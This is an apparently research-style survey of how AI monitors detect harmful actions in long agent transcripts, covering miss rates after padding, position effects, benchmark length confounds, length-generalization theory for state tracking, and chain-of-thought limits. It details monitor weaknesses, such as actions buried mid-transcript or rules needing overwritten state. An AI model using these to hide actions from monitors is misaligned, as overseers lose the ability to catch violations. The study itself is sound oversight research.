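The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with instructions similar to those Anthropic uses to check stored transcripts automatically. Each model read a whole transcript and answered whether it contained harmful actions. The researchers adjusted the wording of the instructions for each model until it wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of clean transcripts. One set of test transcripts contained an obvious dangerous action, and another, from a benchmark called MonitorBench, contained a subtler one. The researchers lengthened both sets with harmless activity from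 real coding sessions.

On MonitorBench, the models missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than in the original transcripts. These ratios depend heavily on the original miss rate. A monitor whose miss rate rose from 1 to 30 percent would have a ratio of 30, but one that went from 40 to 80 percent would miss more additional actions with a ratio of only 2. With the added activity, no model caught all the obvious actions.

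Detection depended on the action's position as well as the transcript's length, and was worst when the action came in the middle. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the MonitorBench transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended reasoning detected only 5 percent of the dangerous actions. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by much less.

Dispersion alone can't explain this pattern, because the ceiling on a token's weight is the same at every position. The models probably also learned in training to rely more on the beginning and end of a long text. They could identify the obvious actions when the transcript ended right after them.

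Martin and Roger tried four ways of improving detection:

- **More reasoning** usually helped. GPT-5.4 did not benefit when the harmless text came before the MonitorBench transcripts, and Opus 4.6 did not use the larger reasoning budget available to it.
- **Reminders** after each tool call, telling the monitor to look for dangerous actions, helped with the obvious ones. They did not help with the subtler ones when 300,000 harmless tokens stood on each side.
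- **Repeated checks** as the transcript grew gave the monitor a chance to see the action while it was recent. More frequent checks caught more.
- **Fine-tuning** transferred poorly. After training on transcripts of 65,000 tokens with artificial one-line dangerous actions, GPT-4.1 became much better at detecting similar actions, but its improvement on lengthened MonitorBench transcripts was not statistically significant. Training it to check artificial logs, such as records of spending approvals, against a written policy helped slightly with obvious actions and made it worse on MonitorBench.

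Reminders help, which is further evidence that dispersion is not the whole problem. They make a transcript longer, so they would do slight harm if dispersion were the only cause.

Repeated checks can take a lot of computation because each one covers the whole transcript up to that point. For the session of 4,000 calls and 600,000 tokens, checking after every call would mean reading 1.2 billion tokens, about 2,000 times as many as a single check at the end. Checking after every hundredth call would mean reading 12.3 million, about 20 times as many as the single check. A system that reuses earlier computation would avoid much of this work.

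False alarms would also add up. If each of 40 independent checks had a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, the monitor would flag 55 percent of clean sessions. Successive checks read mostly the same text, so the real figure should be lower, but an operator would have to measure it. Reading only a short window before each action would take less compute, but the monitor would miss earlier events.

The study has other limits. Martin and Roger did not measure false alarm rates precisely, so they trust comparisons of one model at different lengths more than comparisons between models. The added text came from other sessions, whereas the earlier steps of a real session usually bear on the later ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also released stronger models since the study.

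For rules B to E, the most important limitation is that each dangerous action occupied only a short section of the transcript. The researchers did not test violations spread over many steps, which they suggest could be even harder to detect. Their miss rates therefore apply to rules like A, not to rules that require relating two events far apart in the transcript.

### Missing evidence and unused evidence

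A monitor can also miss a violation because the transcript contains no sign of it. *The Oversight Gap* separates this case from the one in which the monitor fails to use what it has. It scores monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations they catch and the share of clean sessions they approve, so guessing gives 50 percent. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the probabilities of the possible transcripts in clean and in violating sessions, and let $A$ be the set of transcripts that a monitor approves. Its balanced accuracy is

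$$
\tfrac12\big[\,P_0(A) + 1 - P_1(A)\,\big]
= \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big[\,P_0(A) - P_1(A)\,\big]
\;\le\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1).
$$

The last term, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_0$ and $P_1$ assign to the same set of transcripts. If clean and violating sessions produce each transcript equally often, the distance is zero and no monitor can do better than 50 percent. If half the violations leave an unmistakable sign and the other half leave none, the distance is one half and the best possible score is 75 percent.

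In the paper's test sessions, a customer of a shared service asks for a personal detail. In the violating sessions, the assistant gives another customer's detail instead. Some leaked values were as plausible as the right one, so the transcript held no evidence of the leak. Nine language models scored about 50 percent on these, the best possible score. Other leaked values were of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program detected all of these, but the models averaged only 60.9 percent.

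Most of this shortfall occurred because the models did not use evidence they had. They had not been told what to look for. Adding one sentence that instructed seven of them to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9 to 83.8 percent. The same sentence made no difference on sessions without evidence.

The distinction matters for rule A too. If the log records every command, the monitor has a record of any deletion. If it records only that a script ran, the log may look the same whether or not the script deleted the database. Neither a stronger model nor a shorter transcript would help in that case, so the operator would have to log more.

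In the paper's experiment on session length, average accuracy stayed between 49.6 and 50.3 percent at every length when models saw a single transcript that held no evidence. The two models that got worse as sessions grew, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, did so in another condition, where they also received a second run of the same session with the other customer's data changed and a rule telling them to compare the two answers. They had both the evidence and a method at every length, yet they went from near-perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones. Their losses must therefore come from a failure to use the evidence rather than a lack of it.

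Both models are older, but their results mean an operator can't assume a monitor is safe from this problem just because its transcripts are well below hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### When length predicts the answer

Experiments that artificially lengthen a transcript can keep the violation the same, but in benchmarks of naturally occurring runs, longer runs also differ in other ways. A struggling agent often tries more things before it gives up, so length alone can be a sign that a run failed.

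In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested how well length identifies failed runs, using 660 runs of customer-service agents, of which 596 had failed. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random failed run a higher score than a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance. Transcript length alone reached 0.640, and the number of steps reached 0.716. Length reached 0.740 in airline tasks but only 0.456 in retail tasks, where failed runs were slightly shorter. A language model asked to judge whether each run had failed reached 0.433, lower than both transcript length and number of steps.

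A detector based on the agent's internal vectors did best, at 0.787. After the researchers removed the part of its score that length could predict, it fell to 0.679. The detector had learned something beyond length, but length accounted for part of its apparent skill. Locating the error has the same problem, since a rule that always names the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time across the sets of runs they examined. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how much a method gains over the best rule that reads no content.

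This makes it hard to interpret the small effect of length reported in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained PolicyGuard, a 4-billion-parameter monitor, to judge whether a web agent's steps broke a written policy. PolicyGuard made errors on 10.0 percent of runs with more than 9 steps and on 8.4 percent of shorter ones. They suggest that cumulative constraints, such as a total budget, become harder to track as actions accumulate.

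The same gap could appear if more of the longer runs contained violations. PolicyGuard made 1,091 errors on 12,000 test cases, and 90.3 percent of them were missed violations. If violations were as common in the test as in the whole benchmark, it missed about 19 percent of them and raised false alarms on only 1.5 percent of the clean cases. With those rates the same at every length, a group with more violations would still show more errors. The whole gap would appear if 47 percent of the longer runs and 39 percent of the shorter ones contained a violation. Comparing the two groups' miss rates would settle the question, but the published breakdown gives only total errors.

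In another test, Wen and colleagues showed monitors only the beginning of each run. PolicyGuard's accuracy fell from 91.0 percent after one step to 81.9 percent after five, which they attribute to the harmless steps that accumulate before the violation. But the share of cases containing a violation probably also rose with length. Llama 3.2 3B, which missed most violations in the main test, fell from 90.9 to 56.9 percent. A monitor that flags almost nothing is accurate only when violations are rare, so this drop suggests that few one-step beginnings contained a violation and many five-step beginnings did.

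*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests in more detail whether models can find the step where a run goes wrong. People labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or wrong, and 20 language models then labeled the same steps. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched the human labels on 81.6 percent of the steps. It identified the first wrong step, or correctly found that there was none, in 65.8 percent of the runs.

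According to the benchmark's published averages, about 63 percent of steps are correct, so a monitor that labeled every step "correct" without reading it would score about 63 percent. Several of the 20 models scored below this baseline, including Llama 3.3 70B at 54.4 percent. The best model beat it by about 19 percentage points.

The runs were short, and the evidence on length is mixed. Failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of the four datasets. The best model's accuracy in finding the first error fell from 70.4 percent on the dataset with the shortest runs (about 4 steps on average) to 63.6 percent on the one with the longest (about 14). DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning instead scored 69.2 percent on the shortest runs, 49.2 percent on runs averaging 6 or 7 steps, and 65.6 percent on the longest. The datasets' tasks range from answering questions to serving customers, and these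 differences seem to matter more than a few extra steps.

Fan and colleagues found that even the best models labeled too many steps as correct, and PolicyGuard's errors had the same bias. The runs in both studies usually had fewer than 20 steps, so monitors can be biased toward missing violations even in short runs. Transcripts of hundreds of thousands of tokens make the problem worse.

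## Whether a monitor trained on short transcripts works on long ones

Long transcripts are expensive to collect and process, so developers usually train a monitor on shorter ones than it will later read. Suppose a monitor learns rules A to E from sessions of up to 400 calls and then has to check one with 4,000. It may have learned a method that works at any length, or a shortcut that gives the same answers on sessions of up to 400 calls but fails on longer ones. The ability to stay correct on inputs longer than any in training is called length generalization, and it depends heavily on the rule.

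### Rules as counting programs

C-RASP is a small programming language of counting operations that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024 to describe what transformers can do. Each line of a program computes a value at every position in the input, either true or false or a whole number. A line can test which event stands at its position, combine earlier lines with "and" and "not", count the positions so far at which an earlier line is true, add or subtract counts, and compare them. The value of the last line at the last position is the verdict. The cap of 50 refunds takes three lines:

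```
refund(i) = event i is a refund
count(i)  = number of positions j ≤ i where refund(j) is true
breach(i) = count(i) ≥ 51
```

Programs can also count the results of comparisons. Suppose a shop's agent must never have shipped more orders than it has confirmed payments for:

```
early(i)  = shipments up to i > confirmations up to i
breach(i) = number of positions j ≤ i where early(j) is true ≥ 1
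```

No finite automaton can check this rule, because the agent can have any number of confirmed but unshipped orders. C-RASP therefore covers some rules outside the four finite-state levels, although it leaves out many inside them.

### The guarantee and its idealized learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that transformers generalize to longer inputs on every task with a C-RASP program, provided that an idealized procedure chooses their weights. For each length $n$, the procedure considers all transformers with a context window of $n$ tokens and keeps the set $U_n$ that are correct on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens. It then picks a transformer $T_n$ from this set whose complexity score is within $1/n$ of the lowest in $U_n$.

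The score increases with the number of layers and heads, the precision, and the size of the weights. It also penalizes attention between distant positions that depends only on their positions. By the theorem, once $n$ exceeds some length $N_0$, $T_n$ is correct on all inputs of up to $n$ tokens, twice the length used to choose it.

Only finitely many different algorithms score below any given bound, and each faulty one makes its first mistake at some particular length. Once the inputs used for selection are longer than all of those lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

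Unlike this procedure, real training uses only a sample of the possible inputs, and gradient descent may not find the simplest model that fits them. The theorem also assumes that the model multiplies its attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. This is one of the remedies for dispersion, and standard models lack it. The theorem does not give a value for $N_0$.

The prediction nevertheless matched the experimental results well. Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. They found programs for 13 of 17 finite-state languages and proved that the other four have none. The models generalized to the longer strings on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four.

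### Which rules have a program

Finding a program for a rule answers the question for that rule, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether a given finite-state rule has a program. Its running time is polynomial in the number of different effects that sequences of events can have on the state, a number that can be much larger than the number of states.

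The algorithm looks for whole-number weights for the events so that running totals determine the automaton's state. Useful totals must stay bounded while the automaton moves among states it can return to. At the next stage, the weights may also depend on the totals already found. The algorithm stops when the totals distinguish all the states or when no further total helps.

Rule C shows how this can fail. A thousand "granted" notices in a row leave the status at "granted", so a bounded total must give each one a weight of zero, and likewise for notices that revoke approval. The totals then contain no information about the current status, and further stages can't recover it. The flip-flop, the basic unit for overwriting a value, therefore has no C-RASP program, and neither does rule C.

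There is also a simpler test that one can often do by hand. For every pair of event sequences $x$ and $y$, a finite-state rule with a program must satisfy

$$
(x\,y^{\omega})^{\omega}\,x = (x\,y^{\omega})^{\omega},
$$

where $y^{\omega}$ means repeating $y$ so many times that doubling the number of repetitions would have the same effect. For rule C, let $x$ grant approval and $y$ revoke it. The right side ends with approval revoked, but the extra $x$ on the left grants it again. With the refund cap, enough refunds lead to a breach on both sides. Passing this test is necessary for a program to exist, but not sufficient.

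The test shows that a small change to a policy can determine whether it has a program. A cap of 50 refunds per session has one, but a cap of 50 per day does not if the session can span any number of days. Let $x$ be a refund and $y$ a marker for a new day. The left side then ends with a count of one and the right side with a count of zero.

| Rule | C-RASP program? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: no deletion | yes | one count, compared with 1 |
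| B: at most 50 refunds per session | yes | one count, compared with 51 |
| At most 50 refunds per day | no | the count restarts |
| Between 0 and 4 open connections at all times | yes | openings minus closings |
| C: email only while "granted" | no | later notices overwrite earlier ones |
| D: no writes while logging is off | no | each command reverses the setting |
| E: pay only the verified account | no | swaps |

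It can be hard to guess which log formats a program can check. For example, a program can check that a log is made up of blocks that are each either $ab$ or $bbaa$, but no program can do this if the second kind of block is $aabb$ instead.

Yang and colleagues tested the classification on 125 finite-state languages, training small models on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 500. Models for languages with programs stayed almost perfect well beyond the training lengths, while the others soon failed. For each language, they chose the model size that did best on the longest tests, trained it from up to 1,000 random starting points until five runs fit the training lengths perfectly, and plotted the best of those runs. This selection favors success, which makes the failures more convincing. The successes show that training can find a solution that generalizes, but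 not that an ordinary training run will find one.

C-RASP also assumes a fixed list of event types, so it can't express refund limits for an open-ended list of customers. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, with a similar guarantee for tasks whose vocabulary grows with their length.

### Remembering one bit

Before this theory existed, experiments had shown that models have trouble with overwritten values. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained models on strings of "write", "read" and "ignore" instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. After each "read", the model had to give the bit from the latest "write". Rule C requires the same operation, with approval notices as writes and emails as reads.

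The training strings had 512 symbols, and 80 percent of their instructions were "ignore". The transformers were also tested on strings of the same length with 98 percent or 10 percent "ignore" instructions. They made occasional errors on both kinds, at rates that varied between training runs and even within a single run. An LSTM, an older recurrent network that updates a stored state at each symbol, was trained on a twentieth as much data and made no errors in any of 100 runs.

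A two-layer transformer can represent this task at the tested length, so these were failures of learning. Liu and colleagues suggest that when the latest "write" is far back, attention may be spread over too many tokens to give it enough weight. When there are many recent writes, a head may attend to the wrong one because their positions differ so little. Encouraging sharper attention during training cut the errors to about a tenth, but no method removed them all. A monitor could likewise be right about approval status on thousands of typical sessions and still fail on one where the notices are unusually spaced.

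### What position information adds

Huang and colleagues' guarantee covers transformers with no position information beyond the causal mask and transformers that learn a separate vector for each position. For transformers with learned position vectors, programs may also use facts about nearby positions, such as which event came just before, and periodic facts, such as whether a position is even.

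These additions make some rules easier to check, such as a rule that every external email must come directly after a "granted" notice, since the monitor only has to look one event back. A monitor can use periodic positions to tell whether a log has an even number of events, but not whether it has an even number of switch commands scattered among other events. Huang and colleagues proved that parity and the flip-flop remain outside C-RASP even with both additions, so rules C and D also remain outside it.

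Many current models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the query and key vectors by angles that depend on position. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) shows that a version of RoPE whose angles repeat after a fixed number of positions adds exactly the periodic facts to a fixed-precision transformer. This version can't check rule C either. The angles in ordinary RoPE don't repeat this way. According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), ordinary RoPE behaves more like an operation that looks back a fixed distance, and it may make length generalization worse.

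### No formula for a sufficient test length

A certifier might hope to calculate a length at which testing can stop. Given an upper limit on the size of the monitor's program, any two different programs within that limit would disagree on at least one input no longer than this length. A monitor that passed every possible test up to that length would then be correct at all lengths.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute such a length for C-RASP, even for programs that nest counts only two deep. The required length grows faster than any computable function of program size. The same holds for transformers with two or more layers that use fixed precision everywhere except inside attention.

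The proof turns equations into programs. To represent $x \cdot y = z$, the program accepts strings that begin with $n$ copies of the symbol $x$, followed by $m$ blocks that each contain $n$ copies of $z$ and one $y$, plus some marker symbols. Such a string has $n$ copies of $x$, $m$ of $y$ and $nm$ of $z$, and the program can check the block sizes by comparing running totals. Combining such programs gives one that accepts some string exactly when a system of equations has a solution in whole numbers. If we could compute a sufficient test length, we could determine whether the system has a solution by trying every string up to that length. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can determine this for all such equations.

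The smallest solution of a simple equation can be very large. For $x^2 = 61y^2 + 1$, the smallest solution in positive whole numbers has $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$. A monitor that malfunctions only when the counts in its log satisfy this equation would pass every test with fewer than 1.7 billion events. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce that monitor, but a certifier who knows only the program's size can't rule it out.

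The result applies to a whole class of monitors, with no limit on transcript length. It may still be possible to prove that a particular monitor is correct, and earlier work by Chen and colleagues (2025) gives computable bounds for programs that do not nest counts. If the operator caps transcripts at a million tokens, testing every possible transcript up to that length would be sufficient, but there are too many to test.

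A certifier can test the monitor on a sample of sessions as long as those it will read. If 3,000 such sessions produce no errors, the error rate on sessions drawn in the same way is below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This bound doesn't apply to longer sessions or to ones with a different mix of events.

A computable bound does exist for a fragment in which programs may add counts and compare them with constants but may not subtract them. This fragment matches transformers that use fixed precision everywhere, including inside attention. It includes Rule A, and Rule B with a fixed list of customers, but not the rule comparing shipments with confirmations. The transcript length that suffices is exponential in the size of the program, and Yang and colleagues showed that this is sometimes unavoidable. For example, a monitor with a threshold of 65,536 refunds can store that number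 in 17 bits, but until the 65,536th refund it behaves exactly like a monitor that never raises an alarm. For a real transformer, the general bound also grows exponentially with the number of layers and the length of the vectors, so it is far too large to use.

Making a model bigger doesn't necessarily compensate for short training examples. Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Nogueira and colleagues (2021) in which models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers could lead to correct addition of 60-digit ones.

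### Shorter descriptions of long tests

Many long logs have short descriptions. A log that repeats "read a file" 4,000 times can be described by that one event and the number 4,000, which has 12 binary digits. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured test inputs by the length of such a description. They showed that if two programs in the fragment without subtraction, or two in the fragment without nested counts, disagree on any input, they disagree on one whose description is at most polynomially long in the size of the programs. The number of examples that is enough for perfect learning is then exponential in program size, whereas the earlier bound was doubly exponential. This gives certifiers a reason to include sessions with very long repeated blocks in the test set, since random sampling would rarely produce them.

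The new bound also helps explain why transformers fail to generalize on a limited version of parity that the guarantee covers. If an agent can issue at most 100 switch commands, a program can check whether their number is even by listing every even number from 0 to 100, so the guarantee applies. But that program needs 51 separate cases, while a cap of 50 refunds needs only one comparison. In general, the number of examples sufficient for generalization grows exponentially with the limit for parity but polynomially for the cap.

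Zetzsche and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on both tasks with limits from 2 to 64, and tested them at up to three times the training length. On the task that matches the refund cap, accuracy was at least 93.8 percent at every limit. On parity, the models failed at moderate limits. These results agree with the theory but do not confirm it, because the theory gives an upper bound on the number of examples, and training may need fewer. An accuracy of 93.8 percent would also be poor for a monitor, since half the test cases were over the limit.

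### StateBench

StateBench, introduced in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, compares the four finite-state levels over a much wider range of lengths. Each problem gives starting values for 2 to 16 variables, followed by a series of updates, and asks for the final values. The hardest version mixes swaps with assignments of new values. The soluble version replaces each swap with additions to the variables' old values. The aperiodic version replaces each swap with the values it would have produced. In the r-trivial version, every update repeats a variable's starting value. All four versions therefore have the same variables and the same number of updates.

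The researchers trained 275-million-parameter models on at most 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000, 250 times as many. Besides transformers, they trained Gated DeltaNet (GDN), a recurrent design that keeps a table of numbers and revises it at each token. Only one of the two GDN variants can reverse the sign of stored information.

| Model | Three easier levels, beyond 256 updates | Swaps, up to 256 | Swaps, beyond 256 |
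|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position information | declines at once | not fully learned | fails |
| Transformer with RoPE | holds to roughly 2,500, then declines | not fully learned | fails |
| GDN without sign reversal | correct up to 64,000 | learned | declines at once |
| GDN with sign reversal | correct up to 64,000 | learned | holds to roughly 2,500 |

Hybrids of GDN and attention layers did about as well as GDN alone. On swaps, hybrids with sign reversal stayed accurate for longer than those without it.

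One of these results fits the C-RASP guarantee poorly. The r-trivial problems have programs that need no position information, yet the transformers without it failed as soon as the problems were longer than those in training. The guarantee's idealized learner may need training inputs much longer than 256 updates, or ordinary training may find a less general solution than that learner would. Attention dispersion could also contribute, since these models don't scale attention scores as the theorem assumes. RoPE also helped here, although theory gives some reason to expect it to hurt. If a problem has a C-RASP program, that is therefore some evidence that a monitor can generalize on it, but it can't replace testing the monitor at full length.

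### Pretrained and frontier models

The researchers then tested models trained on general text rather than on StateBench. The largest were Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and a hybrid of the same size. They were trained mostly on texts of at most 8,000 tokens, and in a later stage on texts of up to 64,000. On r-trivial problems, every model did well except a transformer with 275 million parameters, whose accuracy fell to chance beyond 8,000 tokens. On aperiodic problems, the 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90 percent accuracy, which slipped within the first 8,000 tokens and fell noticeably after that.

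On swaps, every model, including the hybrids, was at chance at every length. Hybrids trained directly on swaps had learned them, so the design was suitable, but general training did not teach the models to use it.

Scores depended heavily on how a problem was worded. The researchers wrote each problem in six formats, including computer code, spreadsheet instructions, people moving between rooms, and "magic numbers" hidden in an essay. Small models were almost perfect on r-trivial problems about magic numbers but close to chance on the same problems about spreadsheet cells. The 7-billion-parameter models also handled longer problems in the magic-number format. The scores in the previous two paragraphs are optimistic because they are each model's best across the six formats. A monitor that passes tests on neatly written artificial logs may do worse on a real agent's tool calls.

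The last test covered four commercial models released in September 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They had to write out the final values instead of choosing among five answers. All four did well on the two easier levels. On the soluble and general finite levels, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

At roughly 15 to 25 tokens per update, that range is about 400 to 4,000 updates. This is consistent with Lee's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 solved all five documents with 1,000 swaps, since each swap takes only one line and the documents are fairly short. On this evidence, a current model could probably handle rule C over a long series of approval notices, even though the rule has no C-RASP program. It is doubtful that the model could handle rules D and E in a session with thousands of switches or swaps.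 StateBench is less informative about a session of the same length with only a dozen, because its updates are close together, while a real transcript spreads them among other calls.

### Looking for the state inside a model

A monitor can give a wrong verdict because it lost track of the state or because it failed to use it, and the verdict alone doesn't show which. An experiment in August 2026 tested whether the state could be recovered from the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, as it read about 4,000 simulated agent sessions. In these sessions, three failed logins lock the account, and logging out resets the count to zero. The text never mentions the current state. After each event, a simple classifier, called a probe, predicted the state from the model's vectors.

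The probe was right 88.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.9 percent for a classifier that used only the words of the transcript. When the state depended on the order of events, the probe was right 80.8 percent of the time. No method that ignores order could have exceeded 60.4 percent, so the vectors evidently held some information about order.

Where the order of events mattered, the probe distinguished accounts with two failed logins from locked accounts only 50.8 percent of the time, or 56 percent when the prompt stated the rule. Counting to three is easier in C-RASP than overwriting, but no C-RASP program can express this rule because the count restarts after a logout. The daily refund cap has no program for the same reason. The model had never been trained to track logins, so the result is weak evidence of what a dedicated monitor could learn.

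Uneventful turns after the last failed login made the probe more likely to predict "locked". It correctly identified two failures 82 percent of the time right after the second attempt, but only 10 percent of the time after five to eight such turns. Over similar delays, its accuracy on locked accounts rose from 59 to as high as 96 percent. A test with only locked accounts would have made the model appear to track the state better as the transcript got longer.

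The experimenters trained two more probes on separate halves of the data to test whether the model's vectors encoded a definite but wrong count. On accounts where the original probe had mistaken two failures for a lock, or a lock for two failures, the new probes agreed only 34 percent of the time. If the vectors had encoded a clear wrong count, both new probes should usually have found it. The model had probably kept no usable count, and the original probe's wrong answers were probably guesses, even though its confidence in them was 79 to 93 percent.

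## Letting the monitor write out its reasoning

A model that keeps no usable count in its internal vectors may still be able to write one down in a chain of thought, which is text it writes before its answer and can read back as it goes. The model runs another forward pass for each token, and each pass can use what the earlier passes wrote.

### A log of events and states

For rule D, the monitor could go through the session call by call and write down each event with the logging setting that follows it. Logging is on at the start:

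```
call 1: switch -> off
call 2: query  -> off
call 3: switch -> on
call 4: write  -> on
call 5: switch -> off
call 6: write  -> breach
```

The model can write the line for call 5 using only the last recorded setting and the event itself, however many switch commands came before. After the model writes a result as a token, the next pass reads it at the first layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. The number of steps that can build on one another therefore grows with the length of the text it writes.

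Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that this works for every finite-state rule. For $n$ events, their transformer writes $n$ states and then a verdict. The last state is always the latest token, so the model doesn't have to search for it, but it does have to find the next event. It does this by working out its place in the log. A head that attends evenly to the first $k$ tokens of the log, only one of which carries a mark, outputs $1/k$. Every event computes its own position in the same way. The model then turns each such number $x$ into the vector

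$$
\phi(x) = \frac{(x,\; 1,\; -x,\; -1)}{\sqrt{2x^2 + 2}}.
$$

The inner product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(y)$ is 1 if $x = y$ and smaller otherwise, so a head that uses these vectors as queries and keys picks out event $k$.

The numbers have to be very precise. At event 4,000, the inner products for the right event and its neighbor differ by about $2 \times 10^{-15}$, and telling them apart takes about 49 bits. The theorem allows this, since 49 is only about four times $\log_2 4000$, but 16-bit and even 32-bit formats are too coarse. A practical monitor has to track its position another way, such as by copying the call numbers as in the log above.

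### What each length of reasoning adds

The table shows what a transformer can check with written reasoning of different lengths. Here $n$ is the length of the input, and rule B has a fixed list of customers.

| Written tokens | What the transformer can compute | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| none | at most TC0 | not E, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| a multiple of $\log n$ | still at most TC0, with fixed-point numbers | not E, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
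| a multiple of $n$ | every finite-state rule, and more | A to E |
| a fixed power of $n$ | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | A to E, and many others |

A logarithmic amount of text adds so little because a circuit can try every possible text at once. There are only $n$ different texts of $\log_2 n$ binary tokens, so the circuit can check in parallel which one the model would have written and use the verdict that follows it. For a transcript of 600,000 tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 19, roughly the length of a one-sentence explanation. Merrill and Sabharwal's own limit for this case is looser and would not exclude rule E, but they could not name a concrete problem that a logarithmic number of steps helps to solve.

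*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* shows more generally that a transformer that writes $T$ tokens can evaluate any circuit of $T$ gates, one gate per token. The paper also tests the idea on sequences of rearrangements of five items, the problem behind rule E. Small transformers that answered directly were right about 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing one of five positions. Those that wrote out the intermediate arrangements did well. The intermediate arrangements might have helped by giving the models more to learn from, so the researchers also trained models to predict them without being able to read them back, and these models did not solve the task.

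No single limit on reasoning steps is enough for every problem. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that if the number of steps $r(n)$ is at least $n$, increasing it to $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ makes new problems solvable for any $\varepsilon > 0$. With no limit on steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains. Even then, it could not check the undecidable rules, such as a ban on handing over any script that would delete the database.

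To check Rule B for an open-ended list of customers, the monitor needs a log it can use as memory. For each refund, it writes the customer's name and new total, and later looks up the latest line with that name. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that transformers can run ordinary programs this way. If the numbers have $w$ bits and the program does no multiplication or division, each instruction takes a constant multiple of $w$ tokens. No method could do better in general, because writing a $w$-bit number with a fixed set of symbols already takes a number of tokens proportional to $w$. With $w = 20$, 4,000 instructions take the same multiple of 80,000 tokens. Earlier proofs used a Turing machine, which has to move along its tape to reach a stored value, so the number of steps could grow with the square of the program's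 running time (here, 4,000 squared, or 16 million).

The same method works for the case where the auditor must not receive raw invoice rows. A transcript lists copies in the order they happened, so the monitor needs only one line per copy to record whether the new file contains confidential rows.

### Why switch commands need a long log

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that if each head reads only the highest-scoring position, a monitor computing parity must write a number of tokens that grows in proportion to the number of events, $N$. It therefore cannot save much compute by skipping most of the log.

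A model whose heads each read one position doesn't always have to write a lot to account for every event. For rule A, any of the 4,000 calls could be the deletion, yet one head that searches for deletions finds it without any written reasoning. The proof for parity therefore has to show that no similar shortcut exists.

The proof extends Hahn's method of fixing some of the events so that the heads mostly read those. In a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads that writes $g$ tokens, each internal vector then depends on at most $c$ of the events that are still free, where $c$ does not grow with $N$. By fixing at most

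$$
c \cdot H \cdot L \cdot g
$$

further events, one can determine every token the model writes, including the verdict. If $g$ grows more slowly than $N$, some events are still free once $N$ is large enough. As in Hahn's proof, changing one of them reverses the logging setting but not the verdict.

According to Amiri and colleagues, a monitor with this kind of attention needs no written reasoning to check a finite-state rule in AC0, but needs an amount proportional to $N$ for any other finite-state rule. Rules A, B and C are in AC0, so only rules D and E require written reasoning.

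The theorem gives the rate at which the required log length grows, but not the length required for 4,000 events. A model with 64 layers of 64 heads has $HL = 4{,}096$, so at 4,000 events the argument does not require even one token. Experiments are more informative. Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on parity with up to 500 symbols, giving them either the full log or only every $k$-th state. The models succeeded up to about $k = 3$, so the log could be shortened to about a third of its full length, but not much further.

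Writing meaningless text is not enough either. Some models do better on certain tasks after producing a row of dots, which gives them more positions to compute with but carries no result from one pass to the next. The same paper shows that no polynomial number of dots suffices for parity under hard attention, and dots helped its trained models far less than a real log did.

The proof covers only the worst case with hard attention. Chiang and Cholak's softmax transformer can compute parity without writing out any reasoning, and *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes a more recent softmax transformer that does so without layer normalization, but such solutions are hard to learn. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another kind of attention would allow a short chain of reasoning that training can find.

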